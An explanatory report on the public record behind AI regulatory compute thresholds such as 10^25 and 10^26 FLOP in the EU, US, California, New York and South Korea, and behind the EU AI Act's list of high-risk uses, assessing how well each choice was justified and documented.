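# Keeping auditable records of why AI regulatory thresholds were chosen

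## What is an AI regulatory threshold, and what would a record of its reasons be?

An AI regulatory threshold is a cutoff in a rule, usually a number, that determines whether an obligation applies to an AI model or the company behind it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training. Providers of general-purpose models above that threshold have extra duties to test them and report serious incidents. California, New York and South Korea have since written 10^26 into their own rules. A record of reasons consists of the documents that show which options, evidence, assumptions and judgments led to the threshold. A good record lets someone who reviews the rule ten years later reconstruct the choice and judge whether it still holds, rather than guess why the number was chosen.

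Thresholds are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives several examples. American businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under labour law. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face heavier duties than smaller ones. AI thresholds are much newer. The first to take effect was the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office.

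### The basic terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs while it trains a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of the scale. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate a developer would need roughly 1,000 such chips for a year to reach 10^25, and 10,000 chips to reach 10^26. (Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so the true numbers are higher.)

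Compute in this sense is a total number of operations, while a chip's rating is the number it can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rating to its speed. People confuse the two, partly because writers abbreviate both to "FLOPs". The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, for instance, gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Taken literally, the rule would apply to nobody, because reaching that rate would require some 320 billion A100 chips working at once.

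A compute threshold is a cutoff in the amount of computation used to train a model. The clearest example is the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Lawmakers are concerned about models that could do harm on a large scale, but they can't measure that potential directly, so they use the number of operations as a proxy.

A risk tier is a legal category of AI systems or models that carries its own set of obligations. Many tiers are defined by how a system is used and contain no number. South Korea's framework law lists "high-impact" areas, which include student assessment in primary and secondary schools, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Software that grades pupils can therefore fall into that tier even if little computation was used to build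 it.

An evaluation requirement is a rule that a model must undergo tests. A complete one specifies what the tests cover, how testers run them and which result triggers action. American product-safety law comes close to this for lead in children's products, which a laboratory tests against a limit of 100 parts per million. AI laws specify much less. The AI Act requires providers of models above its threshold to perform evaluations, but leaves the detail to codes of practice and, later, technical standards. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves even more open. It requires the largest developers to publish a document describing how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the bill.

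### Three choices inside one line

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and places more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. Writing such a rule therefore means choosing what to measure, where to put the line, and what follows from crossing it. Each choice needs its own reason, because one can be good while another is bad.

The first choice in setting a threshold is what to measure. Lawmakers worried about AI catastrophes could use the size of a company's staff, the cost of training a model, the model's scores on tests of dangerous skills, or the number of its users. Bommasani and colleagues compare such measures by when the figure becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does well on timing because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test scores exist only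 once there is a model to test, and user numbers come later still. Staff size does badly because a small firm can build a hugely influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. A head-count rule would miss such a firm but catch large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

Compute's weakness is that it tracks risk only loosely. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use it alone. Heim and Koessler, who view it much more favorably, still call it a crude proxy.

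Regulators who choose a compute threshold must also decide which computation counts. California's definition, reprinted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt an existing model). A recital of the EU's AI Act, which is explanatory and not binding, also includes the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on that run, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent, and that downstream developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When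 such an improvement uses little compute, neither approach captures much of its effect, because even counting its operations barely changes the total.

Ansari (2026) makes a related criticism in *Beyond Training*. Models also gain capability from computation used after training, when they sample many answers or reason at length, but none of the threshold regimes Ansari surveys imposes any duty based on that computation. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another. A developer could then stay well below every current threshold and still have a model with the capability the thresholds were meant to catch.

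The second choice, where to set the threshold, depends on which mistake seems worse. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of development in 2024 at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier concentrates on the few models with unprecedented abilities and may miss dangerous ones that already exist. A threshold below it leaves a wide margin of safety but burdens companies whose models turn out to be harmless. Either preference is defensible, but the reason for it becomes outdated as the frontier moves. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace, a threshold set at ten times the frontier would be level with it in about twenty months, even if the rule stayed the same.

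The duties triggered by crossing a threshold differ by jurisdiction. In Europe, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. In California, a developer whose model crosses 10^26 must report incidents and publish a short report with each new model. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The revoked American order required developers to notify the federal government at the same 10^26 threshold.

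These differences affect how strong the other reasons must be. A crude proxy is good enough for a filter that only triggers a closer look, but not for deciding which safety measures a company must adopt. Heim and Koessler would generally base that decision on tests of what the model can do. So when a legislature copies a number from another law but attaches different duties to it, the original argument for the number does not carry over.

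### Why a number was chosen, and whether it can be justified

"Why this number?" is two questions, and one of them is historical, about how the figure came to be chosen. California's revenue threshold is an example. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and the committee's analysis lists the increase to $500 million among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

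Whether anyone can justify the $500 million figure is a separate question. A defender might argue that a developer with $200 million in revenue cannot spare the staff to write and maintain a safety framework. A critic might answer that such a developer's model can be as dangerous as a richer rival's. The statute's stated aim of reaching "well-resourced" developers generally supports the defender, but it gives no reason to choose $500 million over $300 million. Opponents' objections to $100 million don't settle whether $500 million is justified either.

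New York's $500 million threshold has a different history. Governor Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with a memorandum in which she complained that the bill lacked specificity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments that followed, which included the threshold, as aligning the act with California's law. Sparing companies a second set of definitions is a respectable reason to match California, but it would have applied to whatever figure California had picked. Anyone who wants a justification for the amount itself has to look for it in California.

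A reviewer needs to know both how a threshold was chosen and what justifies it. Suppose that in 2035 only the history survives. The reviewer learns that $500 million was a negotiated compromise but cannot tell what would count as the threshold failing. Now suppose that only an argument survives, written some years after the vote. This is an after-the-fact justification, a reason supplied later that was not the basis of the decision. It may be sound, and the reviewer can test it against new evidence, but it does not show which facts the lawmakers relied on, and so which changes in those facts would undo their reasoning. If they chose the figure because compliance was expensive, a steep fall in the cost of compliance removes their reason. If they chose it to win votes, the same fall may still be a good argument for a lower threshold, but it is a new argument, and the reviewer ought to present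 it as one.

SB 53 does contain one statement useful to a reviewer. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The lawmakers therefore knew whom they were leaving out, and a later reviewer can check whether small developers have built such models yet.

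### Exact lines are partly arbitrary

Any reason for a speed limit of 65 miles per hour would support 66 about as well, because danger rises smoothly with speed. The law still needs a single number. Bommasani and colleagues make the same observation about AI, where most risks vary continuously but thresholds draw a line at one point. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that 10^25 is right and 1.1 × 10^25 is wrong, and readers should doubt a record that offers such proof.

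The considerations behind a speed limit cannot justify choosing 65 over 66, but they can justify choosing 65 over 30 or 120, because stopping distances, deaths per mile and travel times differ a great deal over that range. Asking for reasons is therefore still worthwhile. A regulator can reasonably write down why a threshold belongs in a certain range, and then the modest reason for the exact point within it, such as that round numbers are easy to remember or that a neighbouring state uses the same one.

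This defence is weaker for compute thresholds than for speed limits, because round compute figures are powers of ten and the next one after 10^25 is ten times larger. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU that had officially been reported above 10^25, and several more that outside estimates put there. They knew of none officially reported above 10^26. Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore have reduced the number of existing models it covered from several to probably none. Convenience can explain choosing 65 miles per hour over 66, but choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 requires an argument about risk and burden. What was written down about risk and burden varies a good deal among today's thresholds.

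### The main thresholds in December 2026, and who sets them

Compute thresholds are in force in the EU, California and South Korea. New York's threshold takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

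For New York, the State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) contains the thresholds, and its *S. 8828* contains the duties. For South Korea, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government page, summarises the rules for foreign companies. Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that the Korean Act leaves the compute figure to a Presidential Decree.

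| Law and status | Line | What follows from crossing it | Who set the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; in force | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, open to rebuttal; notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | European Parliament and Council, in the Act | Articles 51, 52 and 55, via Heim and Koessler; status from Ansari |
| California SB 53; in force | More than 10^26 operations; second line at more than $500 million yearly revenue | Public report on each new model and incident reports; above the second line, also a published safety framework and risk summaries | State legislature, in the statute | California Department of Technology; California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
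| New York RAISE Act; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same two lines | Much the same duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; above the second line, also a disclosure statement filed with the state | State legislature, in the statute | New York State Senate |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force since 22 January 2026, fines generally deferred for at least a year | More than 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria on state-of-the-art technology and broad impact on fundamental rights | Risk identification, assessment, mitigation and management | The executive, by Presidential Decree | International Trade Administration; Chambers and Partners |

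The fourth column matters because the duty to explain a threshold depends on who sets it. American legislatures generally don't have to give reasons for a number they enact, American agencies usually do, and every EU legal act must state the reasons it is based on. The same threshold of 10^26 can therefore come with a long explanation or none.

The body that can change a threshold may also be different from the one that set it. The Commission may amend the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, a measure that adjusts non-essential parts of an EU law. California's lawmakers considered letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, but removed that power from the bill. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature yearly recommendations on the definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether developers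 can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's new oversight office can make rules to implement the act, and from 2028 its annual reports will include any updates it recommends.

In South Korea the chain is longer. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers at the drafting stage: the Act, the decree, ministry notices and non-binding guidelines. The reasons for a single obligation may therefore be spread across several sets of documents. Standards bodies set none of the four compute figures, but they influence evaluation requirements, because a company that follows the eventual technical standards will be presumed to comply with the EU AI Act.

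## What does the public record say about why the compute thresholds were chosen?

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. A reviewer who wants to know why it was chosen has to look in the order and in the papers that followed it.

### Three placeholders in an executive order

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which AI models and computing clusters companies had to report, and set thresholds that applied until the Secretary did so. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also had to report any cluster they owned that was housed in one data centre, had machines linked at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per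 second in total.

Section 4.2 contains no reason for any of the three thresholds, but it does contain hints. Developers had to report the results of tests that measured, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons. A specialised biology model could plausibly give such help at a much smaller size than a general chatbot. That would explain why the threshold for biological data is lower, but not why it is a thousand times lower rather than a hundred.

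The cluster threshold may reflect how long a training run takes. A machine running at 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training is slower. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark's March 2024 blog post on the cost of reaching each threshold, assumes 40 percent of the rated speed, which extends the run to 29 days. The drafters may therefore have asked what machine could train a reportable model in about a month, or they may just have picked another round power of ten. Anyone updating the order would have needed to know which, because in the first case changing one threshold would mean changing the other.

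The order used 10^26 again for American cloud companies that rent computers to foreign customers, where the stated concern was malicious cyber activity. Because the same number covered biological weapons, hacking and everything else on the list, it is unlikely that anyone derived it from a particular danger.

The drafters meant the figures to be temporary. The Secretary was to replace them and then update them regularly, and a placeholder needs less justification than a permanent rule. But the department never replaced this placeholder, and three legislatures or governments have since adopted the same number.

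### What the Commerce Department added

The department could have explained the thresholds in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau explained at length why the government needed the information. It said defence manufacturers would build these models into their products, so officials had to know who was developing them, how reliable they were and how well their owners protected them from theft. On the thresholds, it wrote only that it had "included the technical conditions specified in E.O. 14110", Biden's order, and asked for comments.

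The bureau changed the cluster definition without giving reasons. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre. It moved the 10^23 threshold for biological models to a separate survey. It also specified, citing industry convention, that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A reviewer can therefore learn the reason for this counting rule, but not why the threshold is 10^26 rather than 10^25.

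The proposal's most useful evidence is in a passage about small businesses. To show that the rule would spare them, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and observed that 10^26 was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau did not offer this as a reason for the number, but the passage shows that the threshold was just above existing models in September 2024. A reviewer can compare that with the threshold's coverage in any later year.

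The bureau never issued a final rule answering the comments it had invited. In November 2024, the AGORA database of AI laws listed the proposal as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later.

A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued a much more ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has them can run the model.) The threshold for models was again 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of how many models will exceed each compute threshold.

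The bureau documented its purpose far better this time. It cited an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It described a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, and consultations with technical experts. It justified controlling computing power on the grounds that leading developers had increased the amount used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and were planning clusters many times larger. It also said it wanted to leave nearly everyone below the frontier unaffected.

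In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) now lists the rule as defunct.

The newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A later reviewer who wants to know how much computing power is significant, and why, would normally ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American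 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The working papers behind the rule may therefore be in the files of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

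### Senator Wiener's letter

The clearest reason given for an American threshold of 10^26 is in a letter that Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in the summer of 2024. That year Wiener sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety. The firm opposed the bill, and Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to cure cancer. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quoted Wiener's reply, in which he called the threshold "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He added that developers had already tested the publicly released models for highly hazardous capabilities and that the bill would not cover those models.

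This is a proper reason because it gives an aim (sparing models known to be safe) and evidence (the tests on existing models), and a reviewer can check both. However, it justifies only a lower bound on the threshold. It explains why the threshold should not be 10^24, but it supports 10^27 equally well, since that threshold would have excluded the same tested models and more.

This justification will also date quickly. No publicly available model exceeded 10^26 when Wiener wrote, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028. If developers test those models and find them harmless, Wiener's reasoning supports raising the threshold. The threshold ought to be lowered if a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, because the premise would then be false.

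SB 1047's second condition was that training cost at least $100 million. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, estimated that a 10^26 run on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $104 million, including an extra 50% for bugs and failed attempts. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the bill's drafters considered the conditions roughly equivalent, though his estimate doesn't show what figures they used. If the conditions were equivalent at first, cheaper chips would gradually make the cost condition harder to meet than the compute condition.

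Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the testing mandate with published reports and safety frameworks. His letter fits that law poorly, because evidence that a model is harmless is a good reason to excuse its developer from expensive tests but a weaker reason to excuse it from publishing a short report. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report came out between the two bills, advised lawmakers to state clearly what outcome they wanted and to design the threshold based on that outcome.

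The news story that reports Wiener's reason for the threshold also misstates the unit, giving 10^26 as operations per second rather than total operations.

### Europe's tenfold cut

On 28 November 2023 the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, sent the other member states a draft for the last round of negotiations on the AI Act. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023, document 16097/23) contained two thresholds. A general-purpose model would count as having "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and as having a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Neither the covering note nor the article containing the thresholds gives a reason for them.

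Negotiators met on 6 December and reached a provisional deal on these models the next day, after a first session of 22 hours. By that weekend the compute threshold was 10^25. Negotiators kept much of the rest of the draft, including the two-week deadline for notification and the chance to rebut the presumption. They moved the figure of 10,000 business users to an annex, as one factor in decisions about individual models.

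Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, a report from the time, doesn't explain why the number fell by a factor of ten, and it mentions no compute figure. It places the deal close to a Commission compromise text, which sat between Spain's plan for stricter rules on high-impact models and the preference of France, Germany and Italy for codes of conduct. The Commission's drafts are the natural place to look next, if the public can get them.

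The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* reproduces the Act's own explanation. There the legislators called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and concluded that the law should set "an initial threshold". They said, in nearly the same words as the November draft, that later adjustments should reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. They also required thresholds to be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. The recital explains the choice of measure and how the number should change, but it contains no number and no evidence that any particular number is a strong predictor of either.

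The Commission came closer, giving a rough reason for the value in a set of questions and answers on its website. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by Cohere, an AI developer and critic of the thresholds, quotes the page. In Cohere's summary, 10^25 approximates the computation used for the most advanced models to date. The Commission said it was concerned that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". Cohere dates the page to 2023, the year of the deal, but a reviewer would need the exact date to tell whether the Commission was reporting the negotiators' reason or supplying one afterwards.

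None of these documents explains why the threshold was cut from 10^26 to 10^25. The best inference comes from the November draft, which defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Some existing models had to qualify under that definition, but a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered none of them. Lowering it to 10^25 removed the contradiction. Another possible explanation is that Parliament had wanted requirements for foundation models written directly into the law, and the threshold may have been lowered to win its agreement on something else. Both explanations fit the surviving papers, but they have different implications for a reviewer. If the threshold was supposed to track the most advanced models, it should rise as they grow, whereas if it was a compromise over how many companies to regulate, its age alone is no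 reason to change it.

Outsiders disputed the number immediately. Hacker, a law professor in Germany, called 10^25 too high in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023, version dated 10 December). To his knowledge, it covered only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others. He wanted 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, models that in his view already showed systemic risks. He also cited a study by The Future Society that put compliance at roughly 1 percent of development costs for models of that size.

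Three months later Clark had the opposite worry, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. He estimated that a 10^25 run cost only about $10 million, and many companies had spent more than that, including, he guessed, the French developer Mistral. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The Commission's research centre has since studied whether to update the threshold.

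Hacker was counting existing models and Clark was looking ahead, so both could be right. Nobody can check Clark's claim about what the EU anticipated, because none of these papers includes an estimate of how many models the legislators expected to cover, which the negotiators could have recorded in one sentence.

### Two numbers with better paperwork

In July 2025 the European Commission published a compute threshold along with most of its reasoning. The AI Act imposes lighter duties, mainly documentation and copyright policies, on all general-purpose models. Its definition of such a model requires "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model presumably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images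 or video from text.

The Commission began from another recital of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters (weights) trained on a large amount of data should count as general. It preferred compute to separate limits on size and data because compute combines the two and developers can estimate it fairly easily. It conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy and said it might use benchmarks in future. Then it looked at how much computation billion-parameter models typically use and listed examples in an annex.

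The draft for public consultation had proposed 10^22. A standard approximation shows what was at stake in the change. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. Choosing between the two thresholds therefore meant deciding how much data counts as "a large amount".

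The Commission explains its decision in a footnote. Several of its original examples fell below 10^23, but academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission concluded that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. One can object that a model's generality does not depend on who trained it, so the Commission was partly deciding whom to regulate while appearing to measure generality. Readers can raise this objection only because the Commission recorded its reason. A reviewer in 2035 can also repeat the exercise with newer commercial models of the same size and see whether 10^23 is still typical.

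The guidelines also record who was consulted. The public consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, member states saw a version on 30 June, and a pool of experts assembled by the Commission's research centre gave advice.

The second number applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. They take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission explained that it chose a fraction because running the same extra data through a larger model takes more computation, so a fixed limit would apply to a modification of a large model but not to the same modification of a small one. Dividing by the original compute cancels the effect of size. By the formula above, a company that retrains the whole model exceeds the threshold when it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

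The Commission gave much less reasoning for the fraction itself. It based the fraction on an "expectation" that a model modified to this extent will differ significantly from the original, and cited no experiment showing that a third makes such a difference while a tenth does not. It acknowledged that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which is plausible given Heim and Koessler's estimate that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to training compute.

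### The criticism that the numbers lack scientific support

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led Cohere's research lab, is the best-known critic of these thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she wrote that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 had justified that value over a smaller or larger one. This describes the legal texts of 2023 and 2024 well, although Wiener did give reasons in a letter and the Commission gave some on a web page.

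More broadly, she argues that no good justification was available. A regulator who sets a threshold based on risk has to know roughly which abilities appear at which amount of compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B, a model from Cohere's own lab, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, even though it has only 4.5 percent as many parameters. And some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already appear far below 10^25.

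The Aya comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on parameters, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. A small model can use a lot of computation if it is trained on enough data. The point about prediction is harder to rebut.

Defenders of the thresholds mostly reply that compute is the best proxy available. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, told ABC News that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new hazards will probably appear there first, even if smaller models catch up later. Heim and Koessler consider the choice between compute and capability tests a false one, since regulators can use both.

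These replies are persuasive about using compute as the measure, but they don't justify any particular threshold. Aguirre's and Transformer's arguments would support 10^25, 10^26 or 3 × 10^26 equally well, provided the threshold sits near the frontier. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year to a set percentile of newly released models. Regulators would then have to defend their choice of percentile instead of a fixed number.

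### How much a reviewer can recover

Each threshold's grade in the table depends on whether a reviewer can find out why the measure was chosen, why the value was chosen, which alternatives were considered, what evidence was used and who made the choice.

| Number | Measure | Value | Alternatives | Evidence | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order: 10^26 | No | No | No | No; an estimate of coverage followed in 2024 | President; drafters unnamed |
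| US order: 10^23, biological data | No | No; the worry about weapons is a hint | No | No | President; drafters unnamed |
| US order: 10^20 per second, clusters | No | No; arithmetic suggests a month's training | No | No | President; drafters unnamed |
| SB 1047: 10^26 | No | Partly: why not lower | No | Partly: tests of released models, without details | Senator Wiener, as sponsor |
| EU AI Act: 10^25 | Yes | Partly: close to the most advanced models | Partly: 10^26 is known, the reason for dropping it is not | No | Parliament and Council; who proposed the cut is unclear |
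| EU draft: 10,000 business users | Partly: stands for reach in the market | No | No | No | Council Presidency, in the draft |
| EU guidelines: 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes: 10^22, and benchmarks for later | Yes: list of example models | Commission |
| EU guidelines: one-third | Yes | Partly: an expectation | Partly: a fixed limit | No | Commission |

How well a threshold is explained has little to do with how much it matters. The best-documented one, 10^23, appears in non-binding guidelines and brings mostly paperwork, while 10^25 is binding law and brings the Act's heavier duties for models. Much of the difference probably comes from how each was set. The Commission wrote the guidelines alone, over several months, and had to tell people who had commented on 10^22 why it had changed its mind. The negotiators who settled on 10^25 in December 2023 needed to agree only on the number, not on a reason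 for it.

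## What reasons are on record for risk tiers and evaluation requirements?

The AI Act's longest set of duties applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines without a numerical threshold. Providers of these systems must check their training data, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers software that sorts job applications, grades students and scores borrowers, among many other uses. A reviewer can learn much more about why the Act lists these uses and not others than about the choice of 10^25.

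### How the Commission drew up the high-risk list

The Commission's staff gave their reasons in April 2021, when the Commission first proposed the Act. The European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares four main options: a voluntary label, separate laws for particular sectors, one law with binding requirements for high-risk uses only, and one law with binding requirements for all AI. The staff chose the third and added voluntary codes of conduct for everything else. Outside consultants supplied a separate report, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

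To decide which uses were high-risk, the staff started with a catalogue of 132 AI uses compiled by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They added uses suggested by the European Parliament and members of the public, then screened them all against ten criteria. These included how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether people could opt out, whether they could get a decision reversed, and whether existing law dealt with the problem.

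The staff also recorded what they left out of the list, which was shorter than Parliament had asked for. They omitted algorithmic trading because a detailed regulation already covered it, and elections because two other proposed laws would cover them. They omitted taxation, brokering and emissions control because existing law seemed sufficient and they had too little evidence of harm from AI, but noted that later amendments might add them. That note is especially useful to a reviewer in 2035, who can look for evidence that tax software, for example, has since harmed people.

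The staff also explained their choice of method. Parliament had suggested first naming risky sectors, such as healthcare and finance. The staff replied that a risky sector can contain harmless software, such as document management in the justice system. They also considered letting each provider assess its own risk. This might have caught uses that officials had missed, but companies would have struggled to tell whether the law applied to them.

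The staff admitted that the evidence behind the list was thin. They wrote that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce because nobody was collecting it systematically. They relied partly on individual cases, such as a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court had found opaque and too intrusive. The ten criteria also have no weights or pass mark, so a careful reviewer could apply them to the same uses and get a different list.

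The staff made one checkable forecast, that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk.

### Changing the list

The Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act, but Article 7 lets it add a use only if the use falls in one of the eight areas the annex already names and poses a risk "equivalent to or greater than" the risk from uses already listed. That wording goes back to the 2021 proposal. Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a compilation of changes sought by one member of the European Parliament, contains a version that would also have counted harm to the environment, but the final article does not count it.

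Article 7 compares new uses with old ones, so applying it depends on the record of 2021. An official who wants to add a use has to know how dangerous the legislators thought the existing ones were. If nobody wrote that down for a particular entry, the official has to estimate its risk afresh, and could make the new use look more or less dangerous by choosing a different entry for comparison.

The final criteria also require the Commission to consider how large and how likely a use's benefits are. The staff's ten criteria from 2021 covered only harms, remedies and existing law, so a use the staff listed then might be classified differently today even if its dangers were the same. To remove a use from the list, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

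### How insurance joined the list

The Commission's 2021 proposal listed credit scoring but not insurance. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, asked in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) for AI that assesses insurance premiums to be added. Member states were commenting on the proposal at about the same time, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects comments from 17 governments on the high-risk rules and annexes. It is the natural place to look for a government's argument about insurance, but the Council made only part of it public.

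The Council of the EU (2021) issued a compromise text that autumn. In the cover note, the Council's presidency explained that it had rewritten the article on high-risk systems to clarify the logic of the classification and had changed the list of areas. The new text covered insurance premiums, underwriting and claims. Negotiators later narrowed this, and the final Annex III limits the insurance uses to risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

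The legislators wrote in the Act's recitals that they included AI systems used in life and health insurance because these can seriously affect people's livelihoods and, if badly designed, can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. This reason is sensible, but it also applies to car insurance, since a driver who can't afford cover may be unable to get to work. Perhaps the negotiators thought health data made life and health insurance different, or perhaps insurers persuaded them to drop the other kinds. A reviewer asked to add car insurance would need to know which, because only the first explanation is an argument against adding it.

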